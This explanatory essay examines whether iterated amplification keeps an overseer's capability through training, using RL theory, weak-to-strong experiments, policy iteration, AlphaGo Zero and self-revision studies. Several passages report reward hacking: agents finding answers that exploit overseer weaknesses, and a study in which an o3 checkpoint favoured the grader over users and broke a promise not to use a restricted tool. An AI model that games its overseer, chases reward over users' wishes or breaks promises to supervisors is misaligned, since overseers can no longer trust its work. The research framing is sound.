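Perhaps the agent should copy the amplified overseer instead of trying to earn a high score. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, argued that the two methods lead to the same place if there is no limit on computation. (William_S is the AI safety researcher William Saunders.)

In the post's version of imitation, the agent proposes an answer to a question, and the overseer treats it as the best so far. The overseer then draws others from the set of all possible answers, scores them, and keeps whichever answer scores highest. Training makes the agent more likely to give that answer.

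In the approval version, the agent gives an answer X, the overseer scores it, and training changes the agent's parameters in proportion to

score(X) × ∇ log p(X)

Here p(X) is the probability that the agent gives X, and ∇ log p(X) is the direction in parameter space that raises log p(X) fastest. This is REINFORCE, a standard RL rule. Suppose the agent gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and A scores 0.6 while B scores 1. The average score is 0.64. A scores below the average and B above it, so over many updates A becomes less likely and B more likely. The imitation method makes B likely sooner if the overseer happens to draw B, because it then trains the agent directly to give B.

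William_S claimed that with perfect distillation and infinite computation, both methods end at the answer the overseer rates best. In that case, imitation would not protect against the weak step in the lemma.

Rohin Shah and Wei Dai, another regular participant in these discussions, objected that the first method isn't really imitation. Shah described it as RL that combines random search with gradient steps. He suggested that imitating the overseer would mean asking the overseer the question many times and training the agent on the answers. Dai pointed out that if the overseer searches only a little, perhaps for safety, an imitator should reproduce that limited search rather than the best answer an unlimited search could find.

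William_S replied that the overseer is free to search through every possible answer, so imitation doesn't rule out such a search by default. Developers could tell the overseer to search less, but that might be hard to do without losing capability, and someone would first have to work out what a safe limited search looks like.

Both methods therefore end in the same place when the overseer answers by exhaustive search, but not for overseers in general. If the overseer answers differently, a perfect imitator ends up exactly at f(a), which satisfies the third condition because that condition sets only a minimum. But a small agent may be unable to copy its overseer perfectly. An agent that predicts nine out of ten of a grandmaster's chess moves and blunders on the tenth will lose most of its games, although RL might have taught the same agent a simpler and sounder style. William_S likewise expected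 approval to work better where the overseer's behaviour is hard to reproduce exactly, or where the people who provided the first examples did the task badly. Imitation might learn faster from good examples, because the agent wouldn't have to discover the answers itself, and it might lead to fewer surprises.

The post also gives the example of an overseer that rates moves in a video game while the agent learns to make the highest-rated ones. It isn't obvious that an agent that is better at choosing moves helps the overseer rate them, and if it doesn't, the series stops there. William_S answered that rating a move involves further questions, such as what is most useful to know about its consequences. RL can also improve the agent's answers to those questions, which makes the next round's ratings better. The agent therefore has to be trained to answer the overseer's questions as well as to choose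 moves.

### Searching until the overseer makes a mistake

Dai worried mainly about long training runs. If the overseer has any weakness, training should eventually produce a bad answer that exploits it and gets a high score. Updates then make that answer more likely, until the agent gives it regularly.

If one answer in a million is of this kind, and the agent tries answers at random, its chance of finding at least one is 0.1% after a thousand attempts, 63% after a million and over 99.99% after ten million. The agent doesn't have to be trying to fool anyone, because an answer it gives by accident earns the same reward. So even an overseer who is smarter than the agent and alert to deception may be unprepared for the answers the agent finds during training.

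William_S agreed and thought the problem affects imitation as well as approval. He saw two possible solutions but thought neither was fully worked out. First, the overseer could scrutinize each new answer more closely as the search goes on. This would help if, for every bad answer, there is a finite amount of scrutiny beyond which any overseer would reject it. For example, if H has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting each bad answer, H has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of the first 1,000. If extra scrutiny reduces the chance for the nth bad answer to 1 in 1,000n², the chance that H ever accepts one stays below 0.17%. Second, the overseer could be strict, rejecting many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one.

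In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper on using AI agents for safety research, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that optimising for human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This is a reason to expect the overseer's error rate to rise during training.

Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which 90 are obvious to H and 10 are invisible. H catches 90% of them and seems to be a good overseer. Training on H's scores removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the invisible ones, so H now catches none of those that remain. The agent has improved a great deal, but we can't infer from H's earlier success rate how well H will judge it from now on. This argument comes from Bowkis and colleagues, who don't report an experiment, but it assumes only that training responds to the errors H sees.

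They also doubt that splitting up a task will always give H a better reward. Even if H can judge every piece correctly, the uncertainties in the pieces may be correlated, and an overseer who treats them as independent will be overconfident about the whole.

An agent trained for approval may also come to seek approval itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at several points in an RL run that included no safety training. A model that aims to help its users and one that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the grader (the process that scores the model's work) rewards what users want, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

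One copy of the model was trained on invented articles and papers in which the grader rewards code style A and users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer style B. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy uses style A than the second copy does. A positive gap means the model favors the style the grader rewards over the one users or the leadership prefer. This gap grew over the course of o3's training. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the corresponding gap changed much less.

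The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results from an honesty test. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish its task without the tool. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

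A model that works for the score can still satisfy the third condition during training, because it does whatever the overseer rewards. But in the next round it becomes an assistant, and H can't score most of its thousands of replies. The model has no clear reason to do its best on the unscored ones. It may have kept the overseer's abilities without using them to help H, who would then oversee less well than the model's test results suggest. The experiments measured how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but did not test whether it withholds effort from someone it is assisting.

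### What caution costs

Dai asked whether an agent could quantilise instead of maximising. A quantiliser picks at random from some top fraction of answers, ranked by score. Suppose that of a million equally likely answers, the ten with the highest scores are nine excellent ones and one that exploits H. An agent that picks from the top 1% gives the exploit once in 10,000 tries and an excellent answer nine times in 10,000. An agent that picks from the top ten gives an excellent answer 90% of the time and the exploit 10% of the time. Any choice in between keeps the same nine-to-one ratio, so making the exploit less likely makes an excellent answer less likely by the same factor.

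As a different precaution, developers of language models commonly penalise the agent for moving away from the model it started as. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an excellent answer and an exploit each start with a probability of one in a million and score 1, while all other answers score 0. Each ends at about 148 in a million with λ = 0.2, and at almost one half with λ = 0.05. The penalty holds back both answers equally because its effect depends only on their scores and original probabilities.

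These examples assume that H can't distinguish the exploit from an excellent answer, even with more scrutiny or better assistants. If H can, the agent need not lose any performance. So the words "even if we train robustly" add most to what the third condition requires where the overseer's judgement is weakest. Christiano saw grounds for optimism. He thought that time spent on adversarial training might improve the agent's performance, and that an idea like deferring to human control might not get proportionally harder to learn as the agent's work gets harder.

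### Harmless and useful mistakes

Many of the overseer's mistakes cost nothing. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sorted errors in a reward by their effect on policy gradient training, the family of RL methods to which REINFORCE belongs. In the simplest version of their model, training changes an answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

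p(X) × (score(X) − average score)

An answer that scores below the agent's initial average generally loses probability, so whether H scores a bad answer 0.1 or 0.2 makes little difference if the average is already 0.5. Errors in scoring answers that the agent is very unlikely to give are also harmless, because the probability of an answer X changes at a rate proportional to p(X).

Some of H's scoring errors help training. Suppose an agent gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time, and worthless answers otherwise. With correct scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, the average is 0.31. The excellent answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145, about 21 times as fast. Training therefore moves the agent toward the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues proved that it can stay near such an answer for an arbitrarily long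 time. If H wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01, so the mediocre answer's logit falls and the excellent one's grows. By the same reasoning, H should probably be careful about giving partial credit when the agent is much more likely to produce partly correct work than fully correct work.

This answers Dai only for short training runs. Dai's exploits are also answers that the agent is very unlikely to give at first, but the theorem guarantees that errors are harmless only if the initial probability of the affected answers is below a limit. For a training run of length T, that limit is proportional to e^(−10B²T), where B measures the size of the numbers that represent the answers. With B = 1, each extra unit of training time lowers the limit by a factor of about 22,000. In a long run, the limit can fall below the initial probability of even a rare exploit, and the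 guarantee then no longer covers it.

The theorems cover a simplified agent that answers a single question and follows exact gradients. In experiments with language models, reward-quality measures that accounted for which errors do harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

An accurate reward can also train an agent badly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if the scores hardly differ between the answers the agent is likely to give. For example, an overseer might rank every pair of answers correctly but score all the likely ones between 0.500 and 0.501. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum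 time by ten. In the paper's experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward with more widely spread scores sometimes trained a better model than the true reward did.

That finding complicates the definition of the RL ceiling, r, which assumes a correct reward. If training time is limited and agents learn faster from some wrong rewards than from the right one, an agent in the series could exceed r. This would break the first step of the proof, which assumes that no agent exceeds r, but only in the developer's favour. One could restore the assumption by defining r as the best result the algorithm can achieve with any reward. The performance claim would then be harder to satisfy, because H would have to be a good teacher as well as a good judge.

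### How a small loss grows

Strictly speaking, the third condition is false if training produces an agent even slightly worse than its overseer. Small losses matter because the series of agents can end below the ceiling by several times the loss in each round.

Suppose f(a) = 20 + 0.75a, r = 70, and the first agent is at 20. If training loses nothing, the series reaches the ceiling of 70 in the seventh round. The fixed point of amplification is 80, so H can still improve on an agent at 70. Now suppose each new agent comes out 5 points below the lower of f(a) and r. Solving 20 + 0.75a − 5 = a gives a new fixed point of 60, so the series levels off 10 points below the ceiling.

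Losing 5 points a round lowers the fixed point by 20 because each loss carries over into later rounds. An agent that is 5 points worse makes the next overseer 3.75 points worse, the one after that 2.8 points worse, and so on. Together with the original 5, these losses add up to 5/(1 − 0.75) = 20. In general, if each point of the assistant's capability adds k points to the overseer's, with k below 1, a loss of δ in every round lowers the fixed point by δ/(1 − k). The total is twice the loss per round when k = 0.5 and ten times when k = 0.9. Error bounds for policy iteration, an older kind of training loop, contain a similar factor.

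| Loss per round | Level at which the series ends |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70 |
| 2 | 68 |
| 3 | 67 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 10 | 40 |
| 15 | 20 |

If training loses only a few points, the final agent's performance drops by just that amount, because H with an agent at 67 or 68 still performs above the ceiling and training starts again from 70 each time. Once the loss exceeds about 3.3 points, H can no longer make up for it, and each additional point lost lowers the final agent's performance by four points. With a loss of 15 points, no later agent improves on the first.

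A large value of k does no harm if amplification's fixed point is far enough above the ceiling. With the rule f(a) = 20 + 0.9a from the earlier example, a loss of 5 points would lower the fixed point by 50, from 200 to 150, if scores had no upper limit. The ceiling is still well below 150, so the series ends at 65, which is 5 points below the ceiling. The outcome depends on whether amplification adds more than training loses at every level below the ceiling. In the run that ends at 60, H gains 15 points with an assistant at 20 but only 5 with an assistant at 60, and training then loses all 5.

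### Weak teachers and strong students

The most direct tests of the third condition are experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weak model stands in for the overseer and labels the training data for a stronger one. Researchers can estimate the ceiling on the strong model's performance by training it separately on correct labels, which they withhold from the weak-to-strong training.

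Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this design at OpenAI in 2023. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. When the overseer is below the ceiling, the third condition requires only that the student do no worse than the teacher, so the fraction recovered must be zero or more. Recovering the whole gap would mean that a single round of training reached the ceiling.

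The models were from the GPT-4 family, and students beat their teachers in almost every setting. With the weakest teacher, the strongest student recovered a median of about 25% of the gap on 22 language tasks. The median rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the teacher. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap if the teacher was not much smaller, and close to nothing if the teacher was tiny. Burns and colleagues did better on the puzzles by training a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before.

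Students did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. This task is the most like the overseer's own because it involves judging other answers. The recovery was still above zero, so on average the students kept what their teachers could do.

However, these are averages, and a student that is right on 70 questions may still miss five of the 60 that its teacher got right, which violates the condition when skills can't be ranked. The strong models had also learned a great deal before the experiment, so the labels mostly had to bring out what they already knew, whereas an agent in iterated amplification may have to learn the skill itself from the overseer.

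In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran a chain of this kind that beat training on correct labels. A weak teacher's labels vary in quality, so they trained a small neural network, the trust function, to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether a given answer is right. The student then learned only from the highest-rated answers.

Their longest experiment used chess puzzles and the open-weight Qwen3 models. It started with a 0.6-billion-parameter model that solved 6.9% of the puzzles. Each trained student then taught a larger one, up to a model with 14 billion parameters. The students solved none of the puzzles before training, and the table shows the percentage they solved afterwards.

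| Training labels | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, from the smallest model | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered, in a chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered, from the smallest model | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered, in a chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The chain improved at every step, and its last student finished 8.2 points ahead of the same model trained on an equal number of correct labels. But the last row understates the RL ceiling, the best the algorithm could do with correct labels, because those students trained on randomly chosen puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the filter had selected from the smallest model's answers and replaced every label with the official solution, the largest student solved 43.6%, compared with 44.1% with the teacher's own labels. So most of the advantage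 came from the choice of puzzles.

Some of the official solutions were also poor standards for judging moves. About two thirds of the moves that the filter kept but the data set counted as wrong led to a forced win. A correct reward would have given the student credit for these moves.

The chain also relied on correct labels, which may not be available in iterated amplification. The researchers used these labels to train the trust functions, and in the chess experiments the labels came from puzzles of the same kind. A trust function still worked on a different set of questions in the same format, but it did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. For the transit system in Christiano's scheme, nobody has designs already marked right or wrong. H might train a trust function on smaller problems with known answers and hope that it carries over.

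The results also varied between model families. The largest OLMo2 student, with 13 billion parameters, solved 41.5% of the puzzles when trained on filtered labels and 54.5% when trained on correct ones. Its teacher had solved 28.5%, so by the measure of Burns and colleagues, training on filtered labels recovered half the gap between the teacher and the student trained on correct labels.

In one of the other experiments, the students learned by RL, as they would in Christiano's argument. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters solved 18.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems before training. It reached 26.6% after training with filtered answers from a teacher that could solve only 4.3%, and 27.4% with correct answers. About 31% of the filtered answers were wrong, which fits the finding that many reward errors do little harm. But the student also reached 26.0% with unfiltered answers,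 so most of the improvement didn't depend on the filtering.

Filtering is a form of caution, and here it made the students better but required more data. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the filter so that at most 10% of the accepted labels should be wrong, and it accepted only 16.1% of the teacher's labels. The teacher would have to answer about six times as many questions to supply the same number of labels. Neither they nor Burns and colleagues trained the students to stay benign in unfamiliar situations, so their results don't show what the drawbacks of robust training would be.

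Two theoretical papers from 2025 explain why students often stop short of the ceiling. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) treats a strong model as a mixture of several ways of answering. Training has to shift the mixture towards the right one, guided only by a weak teacher that makes errors. In this setup, the student can learn directly from the teacher's labels or use them as examples to write improved labels for itself, but both methods leave an error that no amount of data removes. An idealised procedure that works backwards from the teacher's labels to the correct mixture would remove the error, but it is probably impractical for something like mathematical reasoning. Other theorists have found conditions under which learning directly from the weak labels is enough, so the limit depends on the assumptions about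 the teacher's errors.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound that applies more widely. Let D be a measure of how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. The student's error then satisfies

teacher's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√D

for some constant C. The left-hand side limits how far the student can surpass its teacher. To do much better, it has to disagree with the teacher a lot, yet training on the teacher's labels works to make D small.

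This seriously limits how far training alone can carry a model beyond its teacher. It matters less to iterated amplification, where H and the copies are supposed to supply the improvement and training only has to keep it. The right-hand side is more useful here because it caps the loss in each round, and closer imitation lowers the cap. But the cap is proportional to the square root of the disagreement, so to halve it from 5 points to 2.5, the student would have to cut its disagreement with the overseer to a quarter. A cap of 2.5 points would be small enough for the series with f(a) = 20 + 0.75a to end within 2.5 points of the ceiling.

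## Training loops whose end point is known or measured

The end points of the numerical series so far depend on the formulas chosen for f, and nobody has measured f for a real overseer with better and better assistants. But for some other training loops that improve a system, train on the result and repeat, we have a proof or an experiment showing where they end. A loop can stop at the amplifier's limit, where another round of amplification no longer helps, or at the learning algorithm's limit, where amplification still helps but the agent can't learn any more from it. The performance claim is that iterated amplification stops only at the learning algorithm's limit.

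### Policy iteration

*From Convex Optimization to MDPs* traces policy iteration to work by Ronald Howard in 1960 and Richard Bellman in 1966. Policy iteration applies to problems with finitely many states (situations) and finitely many actions in each. The value of a policy in a state is the expected total reward from following it from there on, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and no reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

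Suppose a trader earns 0.5 a day in a village and 1 a day in a city, and moving between them takes a day, during which the trader earns nothing. The trader's first policy is to stay when in the village and to return there when in the city.

| Policy | Value in village | Value in city |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in village, leave city | 5 | 4.5 |
| Stay in village, stay in city | 5 | 10 |
| Leave village, stay in city | 9 | 10 |

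Each round first calculates the current policy's values, then finds the action in each state that would be best today if the trader went back to the current policy tomorrow. In the city, staying one more day is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, which beats 4.5, so the policy changes there. In the village, leaving is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, so the trader still stays. After the change, the city is worth 10, and in the next round leaving the village is worth 9. No further change improves the third policy, which is the best possible.

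The new policy can't be worse than the old one in any state. Taking the new action for one step and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as never changing. Taking the new actions for two steps is therefore at least as good as taking them for one, and so on for any number of steps.

A similar argument shows that the loop can't stop too early. Suppose that no change to today's action improves on the current policy. Then following the best possible policy for one day and the current one afterwards is no improvement, and by the same reasoning, neither is following the best policy for two days or any other number of days. Since rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing, following the best policy forever is no improvement either, so the current policy is already optimal.

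There are finitely many policies and each round produces a better one, so the loop must end at the optimum from any starting policy (*Dynamic Programming*, 2024). It's also fast. Each round shrinks the largest gap between the policy's values and the optimal ones to at most γ times its previous size (Scherrer, 2013, *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*). A problem with 100 states and two actions in each has more than 10³⁰ policies, but for γ = 0.9 one of Scherrer's bounds limits the loop to 2,400 rounds, and in practice it usually needs very few.

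Here the amplified system is the old policy plus one step of lookahead, and distillation copies its choices into a table without loss. One policy is best in every state, and the loop improves any policy that falls short of it, so it does no harm that some policies can't be ranked against each other because one may be better in the village and the other in the city. A table can hold any policy, so the amplifier and the learning algorithm have the same limit. The loop also uses the true rewards, which H does not know.

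### When each round contains an error

In large problems nobody can calculate the values exactly. Suppose that each estimate may be wrong by up to ε. In the long run, the policy's values can then fall short of the optimum by at most

2γε / (1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 1.8. On a scale of 10, errors of 0.1% can therefore lead to a loss of 18%.

The formula contains three separate losses:

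- The estimate for one action may be 0.01 too high and the estimate for another 0.01 too low. After a day's discount, the policy may choose an action that is worse by 2 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.018.
- The policy may make such a mistake at every step, which costs up to 0.018/(1 − 0.9) = 0.18.
- Each round inherits up to nine tenths of the previous round's shortfall and can add another 0.18. These losses build up to 0.18/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8.

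The last step uses the same sum, δ/(1 − k), as for a series of agents, with a loss of δ = 0.18 per round and k = 0.9.

The worst case can occur. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) describes an infinite row of numbered states. In every state but the first, one can move a state closer to the first without penalty or stay and incur a penalty, so the best policy always moves. The penalty rises with the state's number towards 0.18 per step. Estimation errors of 0.01 in the right places can make staying look as good as moving in one high-numbered state, and a policy that stays there forever loses nearly 1.8.

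With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is 198 on a scale of 100, so it guarantees nothing, though the loop may still do well. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the method as "not convergent" but stable, because its policies may keep changing but stay within the bound. In experiments the bounds are often too pessimistic, and a few rounds bring most of the improvement.

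Scherrer and Lesner also found a way to reduce the loss. Their method cycles through the last m policies instead of using only the newest, taking one action from the newest, the next from the one before it, and so on. The estimates in each round must be for the whole cycle. A mistake in one policy then can't repeat at every step. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound falls from 1.8 to about 0.44 with a cycle of five policies, and towards 0.18 with very long cycles.

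### Search that throws away what it finds

A stronger amplifier searches several steps ahead. If the values are exact, searching h steps shrinks the gap to the optimum by a factor of γʰ per round instead of γ. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) showed in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that when the values are only estimates, whether a deeper search is at least as safe as a shallower one depends on what the loop learns from the search.

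In the version they criticised, the search chooses the action. The loop then updates its value estimates by following the new policy for m steps and adding the old estimate for the state it reaches. Even if the search shows that this old estimate was wrong, that affects only the choice of action, and the uncorrected estimate still goes into the next round.

One update can then multiply the error in the estimates by up to γᵐ + γʰ. With γ = 0.97 and m = h = 10, this factor is about 1.47, so the error can grow by almost half. Efroni and colleagues constructed a four-state problem in which the error grows by exactly this factor. They fix this by starting the update from the values that the search has already computed. The factor is then at most γʰ for any m, which is 0.74 in this example.

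They proved only that the careless version isn't guaranteed to converge, not that it ever fails to. In their tests on a small grid world, both versions reached the optimum without added noise in the estimates, but the careless version could take about ten times as long. With noise, the careless version ended further from the optimum, especially when m was small.

Iterated amplification should avoid this fault if the agent learns from the amplified overseer's final answer, because that answer includes whatever the assistants found. The fault could return if H scored answers using an old model of H's judgements that was never trained on the amplified ones.

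### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, is the best-known loop that combines search with learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of possible continuations. It uses the probabilities to choose which moves to explore and the estimates to evaluate the positions they lead to. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network's first choice.

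The program plays games against itself in this way. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search results and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger. The search is the amplification step, and the training is the distillation step. Silver and colleagues call the procedure policy iteration.

AlphaGo Zero began with random play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee.

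These ratings include the search. Without it, the same trained network was rated 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, which was rated 2,130 points higher.

So the distilled agent stayed far below its amplified version. Christiano wrote in October 2017 that AlphaGo Zero converges towards a fixed point of its improvement step, but a network at such a point would play as well alone as with the search. Something in the training, perhaps the network's size or the amount of practice, held this network back, since the search still gave it better moves to learn from. That is compatible with the third condition, which allows the agent to stop at r. We can't tell whether 3,055 is r, because Silver and colleagues didn't report training the same network to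 win without search.

Efroni and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero could be improved, because it doesn't learn its estimates of the winner from the values found by the search. The danger they identified is probably small here, because it shrinks as m grows and AlphaGo Zero follows each game to the end before updating its estimates.

Playing to the end also gives AlphaGo Zero an outside signal that Christiano's scheme lacks. If the network rates a lost position as won, the program plays it out and loses, and the result corrects the network. Nobody can play out a transit system this way, so any correction to the agent has to come from H's judgement and the few facts H can check.

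Christiano recognised this difference. He thought that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep an agent aligned, and he hoped that letting a well-meaning agent think for longer could replace the search.

### Amplification without a reward from outside

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether such a loop can work when no outside result corrects it. They chose five tasks with known answers and hid the answers from the training process. In one task, the agent is given a rule for rearranging 64 items and must work out where an item will be after up to 63 rearrangements. In the other four, it must work out the value of a variable from a list of 64 definitions, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, or find which labelled group a point belongs to.

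In the rearrangement task, H can look up what a single rearrangement does. To find where an item will be after 40 rearrangements, H asks one copy of the agent where the item will be after 20, then asks another copy where an item in that position will be after 20 more. At first the agent's answers are random, but H can work out two or three rearrangements without help. Once the agent learns these, H can use its answers to handle four to seven rearrangements, then eight to fifteen, and so on.

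Finding a route is closer to policy iteration. H asks the agent for the first step towards the destination, then gets a second suggestion by asking again or picking a random neighbouring point. If both are possible steps, H asks the agent which leads closer to the destination and keeps that one. The only outside information H gets is which points are directly connected.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with supervised learning on the correct answers, using the same kind of network. Amplification learned all five tasks, with "at worst a modest slowdown" in the number of training steps. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because the loop has to produce its own training answers. The researchers generated these answers in parallel on a second machine, so the extra computation did not make training take longer.

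The direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed H to demonstrate only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per task. A second network learned to imitate how H split questions and then produced most of the decompositions.

This is the closest these experiments come to testing the performance claim, because training on correct answers gives a measured ceiling. The loop came close to that ceiling, so the learning algorithm was the main limit on the final agent. The agent was less accurate than its amplified version at every stage, but these losses did not build up enough to stop the series.

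However, the amplifier's limit could hardly have stopped progress in this experiment, because H was a hand-written program whose decompositions suited the tasks, and it could answer every question with a good enough assistant. The experiment therefore tested whether a real network can keep what amplification adds in each round. It gives no evidence that people could find such decompositions for a transit system.

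Other simplifications made the task easier. The agent learned by imitation rather than RL, so it had no score to exploit. The training questions already included the kinds of subquestion that H would ask. Training started with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones only when the agent predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly, though supervised learning needed a similar sequence.

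### A model that revises its own answers

The amplifier's limit can matter much more when the helper makes mistakes. For example, a language model that keeps revising its own answers stalls at an accuracy of f/(f + b) in the analysis by Wu and colleagues. Here f is the fix rate (the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects), not the capability of an amplified overseer, and b is the break rate (the share of correct answers that a revision makes wrong). If f is 0.3 and b is 0.1, a model that starts at 40% accuracy reaches 54% after one revision, 62% after two and 67% after three, and approaches 75%.

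Wu and colleagues measured both rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two mathematics competitions from 2026. The model's first attempts were right 53.8% of the time. They tried four kinds of revision. The table shows the results as percentages, with accuracy measured after ten revisions.

| What the model saw | Fix rate | Break rate | Predicted limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its previous solution in full | 3.8 | 2.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
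| Its previous solution, with an instruction to check and correct it | 2.1 | 1.2 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Only its previous final answer | 7.0 | 4.0 | 60.6 | 59.3 |
| A solution to a different problem | 14.4 | 13.8 | 49.6 | 50.6 |

Showing the model an unrelated solution fixed the most wrong answers but gave the worst result, because it also made nearly as large a share of the right answers wrong. Even a learner that kept every benefit of such revisions would end up below its starting point.

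The predicted limits are all within two points of the measured accuracies, but the assumption of constant rates doesn't fit every detail. At the rates in the first row, ten revisions should have covered less than half of the distance to the limit, but the model covered about 84% of it. The early revisions probably fixed the easier mistakes, leaving ones that the model rarely fixes. If so, the rates change over the revisions, and the formula is only a rough guide to the end point.

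Distillation then trains the model to give the revised answer directly. In Wu and colleagues' theorem, the trained model approaches the same limit in fewer attempts, because every round of training applies the original model's way of revising. After n perfect rounds, its kth attempt is as good as the original model's attempt number (n + 1)k. For example, after four rounds its second attempt is as good as the original's tenth.

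The experiments used five competitions and three sizes of Qwen3. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, first attempt | 34.8 | 55.8 | 60.1 |
| Trained model, first attempt | 42.0 | 61.9 | 64.2 |
| Original model, after ten revisions | 39.7 | 64.3 | 66.3 |
| Trained model, after ten revisions | 50.5 | 69.6 | 72.2 |

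After training, the smallest model scored higher on its first attempt than it had after ten revisions before training. Continually updating the training examples also helped. After ten revisions, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 74.4% on one competition when it had learned only from its original version's solutions, compared with 83.3% when it had learned from its current version's solutions.

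On the two competitions where Wu and colleagues measured the rates, the trained 4-billion-parameter model reached 67.4% after ten revisions, compared with a predicted limit of 65.4% for the original model. The difference is about one question across both competitions, so it doesn't settle whether the trained model passed the original's limit. The theorem covers exact training on whole solutions, but the real training gave guidance on each word and could in principle end at a different point.

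The models also trained on the test questions, but without the answers. When Wu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on one competition's questions and tested its first attempts on other competitions, it gained an average of 2.4 points in one case and 3.1 in the other. It gained 6.1 points when it trained on each competition's own questions.

All of these results suggest that the amplifier sets the limit, but they don't show how far that limit is below what the same models would reach if trained by RL with correct answers. Wu and colleagues compared their method only with others that use no correct answers. The penalty would be small if a model trained on correct answers reached 75%, and large if it reached 95%.

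### Training the system that delegates

In many of these examples, H always divides up work the same way, so a bad method can limit the whole series. An alternative is to train the system that divides the work. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, using agents that can launch copies of themselves, give them subtasks and use their replies. The copies can launch further copies.

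One set of weights controls every copy, and RL trains all of them together. An agent's reward is

own success + λ × the share of its subtasks that succeeded

The number λ sets the size of the bonus for useful delegation, and it was zero in two of the three experiments. A program checked each result in the experiment that used a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, while a language model judged the subtasks in the other two.

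In the game, TextCraft-Synth, an agent must make an item whose ingredients may also need to be made, and so on for several levels. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on tasks with four to six levels and tested it on tasks with seven to nine. The delegating agent solved 88% of these harder tasks. The same model, trained by RL to work alone, solved 20%, although the whole task fit in its context window. The gap was much smaller on tasks like those in training, 98% against 87%.

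Delegation also raised the success rate from 24% to 40% on 50 questions that each need a chain of web searches. With a larger model that had to gather facts from very long transcripts, the average score rose from 0.20 to 0.32. In that experiment, each agent's text limit during training was shorter than a single transcript, so the agent working alone learned to search for keywords instead of reading the transcript.

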